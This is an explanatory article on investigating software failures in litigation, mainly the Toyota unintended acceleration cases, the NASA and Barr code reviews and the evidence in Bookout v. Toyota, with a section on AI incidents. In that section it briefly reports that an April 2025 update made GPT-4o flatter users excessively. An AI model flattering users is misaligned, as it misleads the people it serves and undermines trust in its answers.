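# How software failures are investigated in litigation, and what investigating AI incidents requires

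## What an investigation of a software failure has to establish

Software controls cars, medical devices, aircraft and accounting systems, and AI models now use it to act on people's behalf. When someone blames a program for a death, a crash or a wrongful conviction, investigators try to reconstruct what the program did and find out why. Engineers, regulators and courts have long done this for conventional software, whose behaviour follows from source code, the text that programmers write and a tool translates into a form computers can run. Investigators have the same task with AI models, but less source code to explain what happened, because most of a model's behaviour comes from training on data.

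The dispute over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars drew in almost every kind of investigator. From the 2000s onwards, some drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. Recalls followed, then a NASA study, a jury verdict, a criminal charge and hundreds of settlements.

### Three separate questions

An investigation has to establish what the system did, why it did it, and who is legally responsible. In a case of unintended acceleration, investigators first ask whether the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine, opened and for how long. They then look for the cause, which could be a floor mat trapping the accelerator pedal, the pedal sticking, the driver pressing the wrong pedal, or the electronics failing. Responsibility depends on the law as well as on these facts.

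In August 2009, a Lexus made by Toyota reached more than 100 miles an hour near San Diego and crashed, killing all four people in it. Investigators could explain what had happened and why. The accelerator had stuck at full throttle because a dealer had fitted a mat that did not belong in that model. Responsibility was harder to assign, because the dealer had fitted the mat, a previous driver had already reported a trapped pedal to the dealership, and Toyota had designed a pedal that a mat could trap.

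The crash that led to the only jury verdict on Toyota's throttle software was harder to investigate from the start, because the two sides disagreed about what the car had done. In 2007, a 2005 Camry driven by Jean Bookout, aged 76, hit an embankment in Oklahoma. Bookout was badly hurt and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, in which case the throttle had responded correctly and there was no software failure to explain. Bookout's lawyers argued that the software had opened the throttle. Any argument about the code had to address this disagreement.

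### Why software leaves little behind

The mat in the Lexus was a physical object that investigators could examine, but a software error rarely leaves comparable evidence. Lawyers distinguish a manufacturing defect, which affects one unit, from a design defect, which is present in every copy. A cracked part can be compared with sound parts from the same production line, but software errors are nearly always design defects, so comparing the crashed car's program with a neighbour's will show no difference. The maker can also cite millions of uneventful trips in cars running the same program as evidence that it works.

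Software with an error may work until a rare combination of events sets the error off. Koopman (2014), *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, argues that testing can miss such errors because there are too many possible operating conditions, timings and types of fault to try them all in a vehicle, and because some faults come and go. Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who testified for Bookout's side.

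Restarting a system can also clear the failure and erase the evidence of it, because a running program keeps its working state in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A driver may do this just by switching the engine off and on again. The National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a review commissioned by the US road-safety regulator, accepts that electronic faults can be untraceable. But its committee noted that many drivers who reported sudden acceleration also reported an immediate and total loss of braking, and a hidden throttle fault does not explain why the brakes would fail at the same moment. The committee's remedy was to weigh all the evidence about an event together.

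The company under suspicion holds much of that evidence, including the source code, test results and complaint files, and outside investigators often need its engineers to interpret it. The company also has reasons to put little in writing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*, Toyota managers cancelled a planned change to a sticking pedal in October 2009 and had staff pass on the order only by word of mouth, so that the regulator would not learn of the problem. The pedal was a mechanical part, but a company has the same incentive when the fault is in its code.

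### Who decides, and how sure they must be

Several bodies may investigate the same failure, and they need different degrees of certainty. In a civil court, an injured person suing for compensation usually carries the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove the disputed facts to a set standard. The Ninth Circuit's *Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, gives the ordinary standard as "more probably true than not true". Lawyers call this the preponderance of the evidence. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant wins. The New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *Burden of proof; greater weight of the evidence; clear and convincing evidence* (2025) states that such evidence is not sufficient. Some claims require the stricter "clear and convincing" standard.

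Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and for most serious offences the prosecution must also prove a state of mind, such as intent to deceive. Evidence that a program could have malfunctioned may be enough to persuade a civil jury but far too weak to support a criminal conviction.

A regulator has a different job. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, looks for defects that make vehicles in use unsafe, and it relies more on patterns across a fleet than on one driver's claim. It also has a limited number of investigators, so it uses a rule to sort some complaints. When a driver reports that a car surged from a standstill or low speed and that its brakes, which had been working, suddenly failed to stop it, NHTSA checks the brakes for damage. If there is none, it concludes that the driver pressed the wrong pedal and does not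 investigate further. The National Research Council accepted this as a way to allocate staff, provided that NHTSA still considers whether something about the vehicle led the driver to press the wrong pedal. Applying this rule is weaker evidence about what caused a particular crash than a finding about that crash, but the two are easy to confuse when a company cites NHTSA in court.

Safety investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, best known for its work on air accidents, look for causes so that they can prevent similar failures, and they leave liability to others. Their methods suit failures with many contributing causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a scheme from aviation that sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, its preconditions, its supervision, and the organisation behind it.

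The company usually investigates first, to whatever standard it chooses. Toyota found in its own 2007 inquiry that the design of certain models made a floor mat more likely to trap the pedal. The U.S. Department of Justice found that Toyota did not share this result with NHTSA.

A single crash can pass through several of these bodies without a court ever deciding its cause. On the last day of 2015, a rented Toyota Yaris left a California freeway at high speed, and five people died. Martyn's *Toyota settlements in sudden acceleration cases echo previous safety scandals* reports that the highway patrol investigated with help from five Toyota engineers and analysts and found no defect that would explain the acceleration. Having no other explanation, the patrol concluded that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake for 23 seconds. It recommended manslaughter charges, as it does after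 any fatal crash, but the district attorney never prosecuted. In 2019 Toyota settled civil claims by the driver and by relatives of two of the dead.

### The Toyota litigation in outline

NHTSA opened its first inquiry into trapped pedals in March 2007, after five complaints about one Lexus model, and Toyota recalled 55,000 floor mats that September. The San Diego crash two years later turned a minor recall into a national controversy. Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles in October 2009 because mats could trap the pedal, and another 2.3 million in January 2010 because the pedal itself could stick. By the end of 2010, the total for both defects was nearly eight million. Complaints to NHTSA rose and fell with recall announcements, congressional hearings and publicised crashes, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how often cars malfunctioned.

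Members of Congress wanted to know whether electronics were also to blame, and NHTSA enlisted NASA's engineers. Their reports appeared in February 2011. According to a reposted announcement by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), NASA found no electronic flaw that could produce a large throttle opening, which left trapped and sticking pedals as the only known vehicle defects behind such events. The National Research Council later judged that NHTSA was justified in closing its inquiry into the electronics.

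The lawsuits continued anyway. Owners who had not crashed sued, arguing that the scandal had reduced the value of their cars. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Regarding Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2013) values the settlement at more than $1.6 billion, including legal fees. The settlement included $500 million in cash, extended warranty cover and a software update for over three million cars. Some reports give $1.1 billion, which is the charge Toyota (2012) took against earnings for this settlement and some related cases. The court entered final judgment in July 2013. The settlement did not cover claims for injury or death, and it meant the court did not have to decide what had caused the acceleration. Both sides had reasons to avoid that decision. After more than 200 depositions and repeated inspections, the owners' experts had still not made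 a car accelerate on its own.

The Bookout case reached a jury in Oklahoma City in October 2013. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied Toyota's source code, testified that defects in it could have caused the crash. On 24 October the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's family. KGOU's *Punitive Settlement Reached In Oklahoma Toyota Case* (2013) reports that the jury also found Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for the rights of others. That finding allowed the jury to award punitive damages as well, but Toyota settled on confidential terms before the jury could set the amount. The company said it strongly disagreed with the verdict.

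Neither the verdict nor NASA's investigation shows for certain what happened in Bookout's car. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013) notes that the jury split and that Oklahoma requires only nine votes, whereas a federal jury must be unanimous. Toyota had won its three previous jury trials, but none of those had involved the software defect that Barr described. The two results do not flatly contradict each other. NASA's engineers looked for a flaw that could open the throttle wide and reported that they had found none, while the jurors had to decide whether, on the evidence of a three-week trial, a defect had more likely than not caused one crash.

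No other case about the throttle software reached a verdict. Insurance Journal reported that a federal judge had cleared Ida St. John's suit over another 2005 Camry for trial. But in December 2013, the judges in charge of the consolidated federal and Californian cases halted them for settlement talks. Martyn found that by late 2019 Toyota had settled 537 claims of death or serious injury without admitting liability, and that six remained. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Martyn that Toyota settled most of the claims because something had gone wrong that nobody could explain. An engineer who has testified for Toyota replied that companies often settle when they have done nothing wrong. The terms are secret and a settlement does not establish a cause, so the number of settlements does not support either explanation.

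In the criminal case, prosecutors charged Toyota in March 2014 with one count of wire fraud, which is fraud by electronic communication. They agreed to defer the prosecution for three years in return for $1.2 billion and an independent monitor. Toyota admitted that it had misled the public about floor mats and sticky pedals. This admission shows that Toyota concealed safety problems, but not that software caused a crash. The charge did not allege any defect in the electronics, and according to Koopman neither the mat recall nor the pedal recall covered Bookout's model year. No jury tested the charge, and The Japan Times (2017) reported that a judge dismissed it in October 2017, after the monitor's term had ended.

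### Written rules and learned behaviour

Investigators can hope to work out what conventional code does by reading it. For example, the software update in the owners' settlement added a rule to the engine computer that, in effect, reduces engine power if the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is down. An engineer can find that rule, or see that it is missing, and work out what the car should do when a mat traps the pedal. Real programs are much harder to follow than one rule (NASA's team analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code), but each line has a definite meaning and somebody wrote it for a purpose.

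Suppose engineers use recordings of good driving to train a model that sets the throttle. A very small model might multiply the accelerator position by 0.8, multiply the brake position by 1.3, and subtract the second result from the first. With both pedals fully down, at 1, the answer is −0.5, and the throttle stays shut. The numbers 0.8 and 1.3 are weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match the examples. With only two weights, a reader can see that the brake overrides the accelerator. A large modern model has billions of weights, arranged in layers so that each layer works on the results of the one before, and a single weight may affect almost every output. It has no single line that makes the brake override the accelerator. The model may put the brake first in every test and then fail to do so in some unusual situation, and an investigator with a perfect copy of the weights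 could read every number without learning why.

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Even its makers can struggle to explain its behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company could only hypothesise that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem.

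Some AI failures are less opaque, because a product contains more than a model. A month later, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. These instructions are written in ordinary sentences, so anyone with access could have read them. Investigators can also use ordinary code review to examine the scaffolding, which is the conventional code that builds a model's inputs, runs its tools and handles its outputs.

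Governments have begun to agree on which of these events to count. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

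- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If such harm is plausible but has not happened, the event is an AI hazard.

The definition does not require a defect. If someone uses a model to hurt people, that is an incident even if the model works exactly as its developer intended. The definition does require that the AI system contributed to the harm, so anyone who applies the label has already made a judgement about cause, often from press reports. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may need additional guidelines to obtain information about causes from those with privileged access to the system.

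## How experts examined Toyota's throttle software

NASA's engineers and Michael Barr's team, both from outside Toyota, got access that investigators often lack and read the source code of the 2005 Camry's engine computer. Only Barr's team concluded that the code contained faults that could open the throttle wide. Much of the disagreement arose because the teams had different information about the car and different amounts of time.

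### NASA's review

NASA approved the study in March 2010 and dated its report January 2011. More than 30 engineers and scientists took part, including specialists in software, electronics, radio interference and human behaviour. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes "unrestricted access" to the throttle system's design and source code.

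The work on the software was shorter, lasting four months from mid-April to mid-August 2010, according to NASA's separate software appendix. The code could not leave premises that Toyota controlled, so the engineers read it on Toyota's computers in a company building in Torrance, California, and later also in a law firm's offices in San Jose. The programmers' comments were in Japanese. Toyota's staff met the team several times a day, answered more than 100 formal requests and flew in specialists from Japan.

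The engineers began with static analysis tools, which scan source code for suspicious patterns without running it. They used several because different tools tend to flag different things. One tool marked 962 places where the program might write past the end of a block of memory. Another found that the program wrote 17 bytes into a 16-byte block, but the team checked and found that the extra byte did no harm. None of the warnings led them to a cause of unintended acceleration.

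NASA's engineers also used a model checker, a tool that tries every possible sequence of events in a model of part of a program. If no sequence breaks a stated rule, the model is proved correct on that point. Of the six models they checked, three passed and two showed possible problems that depended on unrealistic delays, so the engineers dismissed them. The sixth model covered the routine that learns the accelerator pedal's resting position, and the check was inconclusive. To resolve it, the engineers needed a realistic simulation of the rest of the car, but Toyota had none, and building one could have taken months.

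NASA considered two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without recording an error code. Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors might together imitate a pressed pedal, or the main processor might malfunction without the second processor noticing. The engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to such a malfunction and found none. They concluded that their tests and analysis had not shown Toyota's electronics to be "a likely cause of large throttle openings" like those drivers had reported. They added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur" and "does not vindicate the system".

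The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, announced a stronger conclusion, telling reporters that "the verdict is in" and that no electronic cause existed for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the National* (Kane, Liberman and colleagues, 2011), a critique from the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, quotes his remarks.

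NASA's engineers found some electronic faults with smaller effects. Several could open the throttle by less than 5 degrees, and one could make it jump to 15 degrees in certain conditions if the driver was pressing the pedal. In each case the driver could stop the effect by releasing the pedal or braking. The engineers did not study faults caused by tight timing margins or assess how Toyota managed safety during development, and they could not watch signals inside the engine computer as it ran.

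### Barr's review

*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr's slides for the Bookout trial, describes a longer review under tighter security. Barr and colleagues, including three other engineers from his firm, worked in a secure room in Maryland under confidentiality agreements. They had access for about 18 months and could read code for several models built between roughly 2002 and 2010. The 18 months are calendar time and don't measure how many hours the team worked. The team could also start from NASA's results.

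Barr's team also had the software for the Camry's monitor chip. NASA had judged the car's safety system without ever seeing this code. The chip, the system's last safeguard, was in the engine computer and was supposed to catch the main processor's mistakes. Toyota's supplier, Denso, wrote the chip's software, and a Toyota witness named Ishii testified that Toyota did not receive the code or review its design.

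Barr prepared the slides to persuade a jury on behalf of one side, and they do not include his full reasoning. Readers can compare some of the slides' factual claims with NASA's documents.

### From the pedal to the throttle

When a driver pressed the accelerator, the engine computer moved the throttle in four steps:

1. Two sensors on the pedal turned its position into voltages.
2. The monitor chip converted the voltages into numbers and sent them to the main processor.
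3. A program on the main processor calculated how far the throttle should open and wrote the answer to one place in memory.
4. Another program read that answer and drove the motor that turned the throttle.

The main processor ran 24 such programs, known as tasks, which took turns many times a second. In his slides, Barr calls the task in step 3 "Task X." It also handled cruise control and several safety checks, and it normally recalculated the throttle command every eight milliseconds.

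An operating system controlled which task ran next. It kept one bit of memory, a 1 or 0, for each task. If an error changed a task's bit, the operating system stopped running that task, which Barr calls task death. A bit can change because faulty code writes to the wrong place in memory or because a disturbance in the hardware flips it.

If Task X died while the motor task kept running, the motor would continue to follow the last throttle command. Pressing or releasing the accelerator would have no effect. An error could also change the throttle command itself, and the motor task could not distinguish the wrong number from a real request by the driver. Barr argued that a single burst of corruption could both kill Task X and change the throttle command.

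Toyota protected some values by storing a second copy with every bit inverted. Suppose a throttle command of 20 were stored this way. In eight bits, it is 00010100, and its inverted copy is 11101011. If one bit flips and changes the first number to 01010100, which is 84, the second is no longer its inverse and the software can reject the value. NASA's main report states that Toyota protected the throttle control variables by storing multiple copies. Barr found that Toyota had not stored such copies of the throttle command or the operating system's own data, including the task bits.

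NASA's software appendix is closer to Barr on this point than the main report is, because the appendix describes such copies only for "a small set of critical parameters". Barr also wrote that NASA had been wrongly told that the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits.

### Why the safety checks could miss a dead task

Toyota's software also had five fail-safe modes, ranging from limiting the throttle to switching off the engine. But according to Barr, all five ran inside Task X, so if Task X stopped, they would stop too, just when the driver needed them. Most of the error codes also depended on Task X.

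The next defence was a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless the software keeps resetting it. A good design resets the timer only after checking that every task is working. Barr found that a clock-driven routine reset the Camry's timer and could do so even when most of the tasks had stopped running. The software also discarded most of the operating system's error messages.

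The remaining safeguard was the monitor chip. It could detect that Task X had stopped running by comparing brake signals, but only if the driver then pressed or released the brake pedal. A driver who was already braking when the task stopped, even lightly, had to take their foot completely off the brake before the check would work, which few drivers in a runaway car would think to do.

Barr supported this account with tests in which tasks died in real cars. In one, a car with a set speed of 68 miles an hour accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The slides also list results for all 24 tasks, drawing partly on tests by Arora, whom Koopman identifies as Toyota's software expert at the trial. For 15 of the tasks, the safety systems failed to detect the task's death in at least one test. For four more, they responded only if the driver moved a pedal. The watchdog detected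 the death of only one task.

These tests are good evidence of what the car would do once a task had died, but not of how often tasks died on the road. They also cover only a small part of what could go wrong. Each of the 24 tasks can be alive or dead, which gives 2²⁴, or more than 16 million, combinations, without counting variations in the car's speed or the driver's actions.

Koopman criticised the layout of the whole system. According to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), he told the jury that a safety-critical system is unsafe if it has a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure alone can make the whole system dangerous. The usual remedy is to have two computers read the pedal independently and compare results. They carry on if the readings are close, such as 15 and 16 degrees, but shut down or restart if they are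 far apart, such as 16 and 30. Toyota's two chips could not check each other in this way because they shared the converter that turned voltages into numbers.

NASA described the same arrangement more favourably, as a tiered fail-safe design with a main system and a monitor. But its engineers were looking for a realistic failure that got past the protections, while Koopman was assessing whether the design ruled such failures out, a test it can fail even if nobody has found one.

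### The stack calculation

Barr's most easily checked disagreement with Toyota concerned the stack, a block of memory for temporary data. A program is made up of functions that each do one job, and each function uses part of the stack until it finishes. When one function calls another, both need space at the same time, so long chains of calls use the most memory.

Toyota reserved 4,096 bytes and told NASA that the program would use at most 1,688 of them. Barr calculated that the program could use 94% of the bytes before allowing for recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions.

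| | Bytes | Share of the stack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reserved by Toyota | 4,096 | 100% |
| Maximum use, according to Toyota | 1,688 | 41% |
| Maximum use before recursion, according to Barr | about 3,850 | 94% |
| Left for recursion, on Barr's figure | about 246 | 6% |

Barr listed several things that Toyota's analysis left out. It missed calls made through pointers, where the program looks up which function to call as it runs. It ignored about 350 functions that came from ready-made libraries or were written in assembly language, which is close to the form the processor runs. It also left out the memory that the operating system needs to switch between tasks, which Barr considered an especially large mistake.

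NASA already knew that recursion made Toyota's figure uncertain. The tool that calculated the figure came with a warning that it could not count recursive calls, because it could not tell how many times they would repeat. To allow for this, Toyota reserved more than twice the calculated maximum. Its engineers also said that recursion could happen only once on any path through the code. NASA's engineers traced one of the three places where recursion occurred and found two loops, which Toyota then confirmed. They did not analyse the other two places.

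The size of the margin determines how much this matters. Suppose each extra pass through a loop needed 100 bytes. The stack would have room for 24 passes on Toyota's figure, but only two on Barr's. The operating system's data lay past the end of the stack, so an overflow could overwrite the bits that kept tasks running, and the car would have no reversed copy of those bits with which to detect the change.

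Toyota argued that an overflow would corrupt memory, cause the software to malfunction and make the watchdog restart the computer. Its engineers had never seen such a restart in testing, so they concluded that the stack did not overflow. NASA also thought that a malfunction caused by recursion would very probably lead to a restart. But this argument works only if the watchdog detects the damage. If Barr was right that it failed to detect the deaths of most tasks, the absence of restarts is weak evidence that the stack had not overflowed. Barr added that Toyota could have monitored the stack while the car was running, as the cheaper 2005 Corolla did.

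Barr's 94% figure for stack use is a calculated worst case. It means the software had much less spare stack space than Toyota had told NASA, but it is not evidence that the stack ever overflowed in a car on the road.

### What the code metrics can show

Both teams also measured the general quality of the code, and here their results were closer. NASA counted 11,528 global variables that any part of the program could read or change while it ran. Heavy use of global variables makes errors harder to trace, because a wrong value might have come from almost anywhere in the program. Toyota said its engineers had checked by hand whether tasks could interfere with one another's data. NASA estimated that a thorough check of this kind would take 17 to 34 weeks. Its engineers checked a small random sample and found nothing wrong.

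Barr measured each function's complexity with a score that rises with the number of decisions in its code. A function that returns the larger of two numbers makes one decision and scores 2. Engineers often treat a function that scores more than 50 as untestable because it has too many paths. Barr found 67 such functions in the Camry's software, including the one that calculated the throttle angle, which scored over 100.

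NASA and Barr both checked Toyota's code against MISRA-C, a set of rules developed for the motor industry for writing safer programs in the language C. NASA checked 35 of the rules and counted more than 7,000 violations, while Barr checked the full set and counted more than 80,000. But nearly 99% of NASA's total came from three rules about macros, which are shorthand that a tool expands before it translates the program. Breaking those rules can make code confusing without making it do the wrong thing. Toyota also had its own rules, and Barr found that the code broke at least 32% of them. Koopman accepted that Toyota could use something just as good in place of the industry's safety guidelines, but testified that it had not done so.

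The code looked better on some measurements. One of NASA's tools produced 1.41 warnings per thousand lines, or 0.74 counting comments and blank lines as lines. NASA regarded a figure near or below one as a sign of well-managed development. Lawyers for either side could therefore have cited figures from the report to support their case.

Ishii, the Toyota witness, accepted in a deposition that all software has bugs and said what matters is whether a bug is important. Code metrics cannot settle that, because they do not identify a particular fault or show that it can open a throttle, but they can show how likely reviewers are to have missed something. As Barr argued, code with thousands of shared variables and functions too complex to test probably contains undiscovered faults. For the same reason, NASA's failure to find one in four months is weaker evidence that none existed.

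### Barr's five practices

Barr recommends five practices to lawyers and experts who need to examine a device's software. In 2011, before the Bookout trial, Barr used these practices to criticise NASA's review, relying on the censored public reports. NASA had followed some of the practices better than others.

Barr's first advice is to ask for the company's list of known faults. Faults tend to cluster, so reviewers can use the list to decide where to look. Barr complained that NASA had apparently not used one. In slides for the trial, however, Barr stated that Toyota had no bug-tracking system, in which case there may have been no proper list to request. The lack of one would itself be evidence about how carefully Toyota managed its software.

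Reviewers should also insist on the executable program, which is what the device runs, since some of the source code may never be used. NASA's engineers built an executable from the same compiled files as the production car. They started only in mid-July, about a month before the software study ended, and described the results as intermediate. They also replaced the operating system with a simple fixed schedule, so their version lacked the task bits central to Barr's theory and could not have reproduced that kind of task death.

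The third practice is to recreate the company's tools and build the program from its source code. The build will usually fail if files are missing. If the result matches the program in the product bit for bit, the reviewers have the right version. NASA's build included more than 1,700 modules, which is good evidence that Toyota had supplied most of the main processor's code. But the build lacked the operating system, so it could not match the car's program exactly. A successful build also would not have revealed a gap in the monitor chip's code, because that chip ran a separate program.

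Barr also advises asking for the code's full version history. A fault might exist in one release and disappear from the next, perhaps by accident, so its absence from the later release would not show that cars with the earlier one were free of it. Toyota gave NASA software for several model years and engines, but NASA had time to study mainly the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. A complete history of Toyota's software may not have existed. Koopman testified, citing Ishii, that Toyota did not use a system for retrieving past versions of its software and tools.

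NASA did best on the last practice, examining the hardware along with the code. Its engineers tested pedals, engine computers and throttles on a bench, and they studied six cars bought from owners who had complained. They exposed the cars to radio interference well above the levels used for certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none accelerated. But the engineers lacked important facts about the hardware. Toyota treated details of the main processor as a trade secret, so the tool that estimated how long tasks would take had to simulate a similar processor. And if Barr was right about the memory, NASA mistakenly believed that the car had protection against flipped bits.

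### Secrecy in both reviews

Outsiders could not fully check NASA's work because the regulator blacked out parts of the reports before publishing them. Kane and colleagues complained that this did not allow "a real peer review". The hidden material included details of the throttle motor's controller, cruise control, error codes, and faults in how the software learned the pedal's position. The regulator said it was protecting business secrets. Kane and colleagues replied that some of the material was not secret and some of the systems were obsolete. Even the number of software tasks is blank in a published copy of NASA's software appendix, although Barr's slides later gave it as 24.

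Kane and colleagues also questioned the review's independence. They pointed out that NASA's team had no specialist in engine control and relied heavily on Toyota's engineers. Exponent, a firm that Toyota's lawyers had hired to help defend the company, provided an analysis of warranty claims, but the regulator did not name it as the source. Arora, who later testified for Toyota, was also from Exponent.

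NASA relied mainly on models of the code, but it also ran Toyota's compiled code in a development environment and tested real engine computers on the bench and in cars. The critics therefore overstated the problem when they argued that NASA had tested models rather than the code itself on the car's own computer. The stronger objection is that NASA never had the complete software for both chips to test together.

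Barr's work is even harder to check. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr claimed to have found what NASA had looked for, but said readers would probably not find the 800-page expert report outside the court system. The public has redacted versions of the slides and trial testimony. The term "Task X" replaces a name that the court kept out of the public record, according to press reports reposted by jessiepowell (2014). In 2011, Barr argued that regulators should prevent settlements from hiding technical findings about safety.

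The missing detail has made the findings hard to assess, even for interested engineers. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a message to a system safety mailing list, one reader of Barr's testimony asked for a summary of the code inspection's findings because they could not get a clear idea of them from the available material. Other engineers can follow Barr's argument about the stack, for example, but they cannot repeat the calculation without Toyota's code.

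## The argument from software defects to a single crash

Bookout's lawyers could not win on Barr's findings about the code alone. Every 2005 Camry with the same engine computer ran that code, and almost all of their trips ended safely. To connect the software to the crash of September 2007, Barr gave the jury a chain of events:

1. An error in memory killed Task X, the program that calculated the throttle command, perhaps along with other tasks.
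2. The throttle was already open, or the error opened it, and it stayed open.
3. None of the fail-safes closed it.
4. The brakes lost their power assistance, so Bookout could not stop the car.
5. No other cause fitted the evidence.

The fourth step depends on how car brakes work. An engine creates a partial vacuum when its throttle is nearly closed, and the brake booster uses that vacuum to multiply the force of the driver's foot. With the throttle wide open, the booster has only a small reserve, and a driver who pumps the pedal uses it up. Koopman cited NHTSA measurements from several vehicles showing that drivers needed between 15 and 44 pounds of force on the pedal to hold a car against a wide-open throttle with vacuum, and about 175 pounds on average without it. Many 76-year-olds could not press that hard.

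In the trial slides, Barr conceded that he "cannot identify with 100% certainty the specific software defects" involved. He blamed this uncertainty on Toyota's design, because the software kept no record of such errors and restarting the engine cleared them. In a statement after the verdict, which the Center for Auto Safety reproduced, he claimed more confidently to have found the specific defects that NASA could not. Both statements can be true if Barr had found several faults that could cause acceleration but did not know which had affected Bookout's car.

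### Evidence from the crash

Bookout was taking an exit ramp off Highway 69 when the car failed to slow. The Safety Record (2013), a publication sympathetic to the plaintiffs, reports that she applied the parking brake after the ordinary brakes failed to stop it. The right rear tyre left a 150-foot skid mark and the left rear tyre left a 25-foot one. The car still crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit the embankment.

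Graham Esdale, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told The Safety Record that the verdict rested partly on these marks, because they showed that Bookout was braking and because Toyota could not explain them. According to Koopman, they implied that the throttle was open while she braked. Toyota's lawyer suggested that she had pumped the accelerator by mistake and pressed the brake too late.

The marks are good evidence that Bookout was trying to stop, but weaker evidence of which pedal she was pressing. A parking brake acts on the rear wheels, and a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake may also use the parking brake, thinking the regular brakes have failed.

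Barr listed four further reasons for blaming the electronics:

- The car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle was closed, a point he credited to McCort.
- Schwarz, the passenger, had described an alert driver using the brakes.
- Photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal.
- Experts had found no mechanical problem at any inspection of the car.

The photographs and inspections count against two other explanations, but they do not distinguish a software fault from a driver pressing the wrong pedal, since neither would leave physical damage. The stopping distance does not help much either, because the throttle would be open in both cases. Schwarz's account is therefore the most useful evidence, although a passenger can more easily see that a driver is trying to brake than which pedal is down. A recording of the pedals might have settled the question,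 but *Embedded Expert* (2013) notes that the 2005 Camry had no black box.

### Killing tasks on purpose

Barr's side tested part of the theory by fault injection, deliberately causing an error to see what follows. In these tests, a car accelerated past 90 miles an hour after a software task stopped running.

In another run, the testers killed Task X while the driver was pressing the brake lightly. The car kept going at about 45 miles an hour for more than 30 seconds. Pressing the accelerator made no difference, and no fail-safe acted until the driver took their foot completely off the brake. Barr titled this result "UA forever" (UA stands for unintended acceleration).

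A car cannot normally hold 45 miles an hour on a level road with its engine idling, so the throttle was presumably open before the task died. The driver may have been pressing both pedals. The run supports the claim that an open throttle can stay open after the task dies, but it does not explain how the throttle could have opened in a car whose driver was braking for an exit.

In September 2014, the owner of a 2010 Corolla asked NHTSA to investigate surges at low speed. The owner cited Barr's slides, so NHTSA assessed the tests in its reply. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) states that killing Task X did not suddenly increase throttle opening or cause any loss of braking. No one had reproduced a task death, or any other software failure that caused sudden acceleration, in ordinary driving.

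Barr replied in The Safety Record's *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition* that fault injection in two production Toyotas had confirmed that software malfunctions could explain at least some of the reported incidents. He had tried to contact NHTSA's investigators, but they never called back, and he understood that nobody at NHTSA or NASA had read his expert report. NHTSA also had reason to defend its position, because it had closed several earlier inquiries into the same kind of complaint.

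The tests show what happens after a task dies, but not how often tasks die on their own, because the testers had to kill the tasks themselves.

### Many possible failures, unknown frequency

Barr told the jury that the tests had sampled only a tiny part of what could go wrong. There are 16,777,216 combinations of live and dead tasks, and only one has every task working. Testing each of the others for one minute would take about 32 years. Barr added that each task could die in thousands of different states of the car and its software.

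This is a good reason to distrust a claim that testing has ruled out a dangerous failure, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen, because the combinations are not equally likely. Only 24 of them involve the death of a single task, and 276 involve the deaths of exactly two. If errors usually kill one task, those 24 cases will account for most failures on the road, and the millions of others for very few. If one error often kills many tasks, as Barr thought possible, the others will account for a much larger share.

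Koopman used published research on computer chips to estimate how often dangerous hardware faults would occur. He assumed one hardware fault per 100,000 hours of running, the favourable end of the range, and that 2% of faults would be dangerous, which gives 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year. If owners drive each car for an hour a day, the cars from one model year run for a total of about 157 million hours annually. At that rate, there would be about 31 dangerous faults a year, or one every 11.6 days, for each chip in the design. Software errors would add to the total.

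This would also explain why Toyota's own tests found nothing. Koopman estimated that they covered about 35 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is less than 1.2 million hours, and his rate implies about 0.25 dangerous faults in that time.

But this calculation counts any fault that could do harm as "dangerous", and Koopman accepted that the fail-safes would catch some of them. The 2% is a general figure, not a measurement of Toyota's chip. The calculation therefore makes it plausible that serious faults occurred somewhere in the fleet, but it does not show how many of them killed Task X and left the throttle open.

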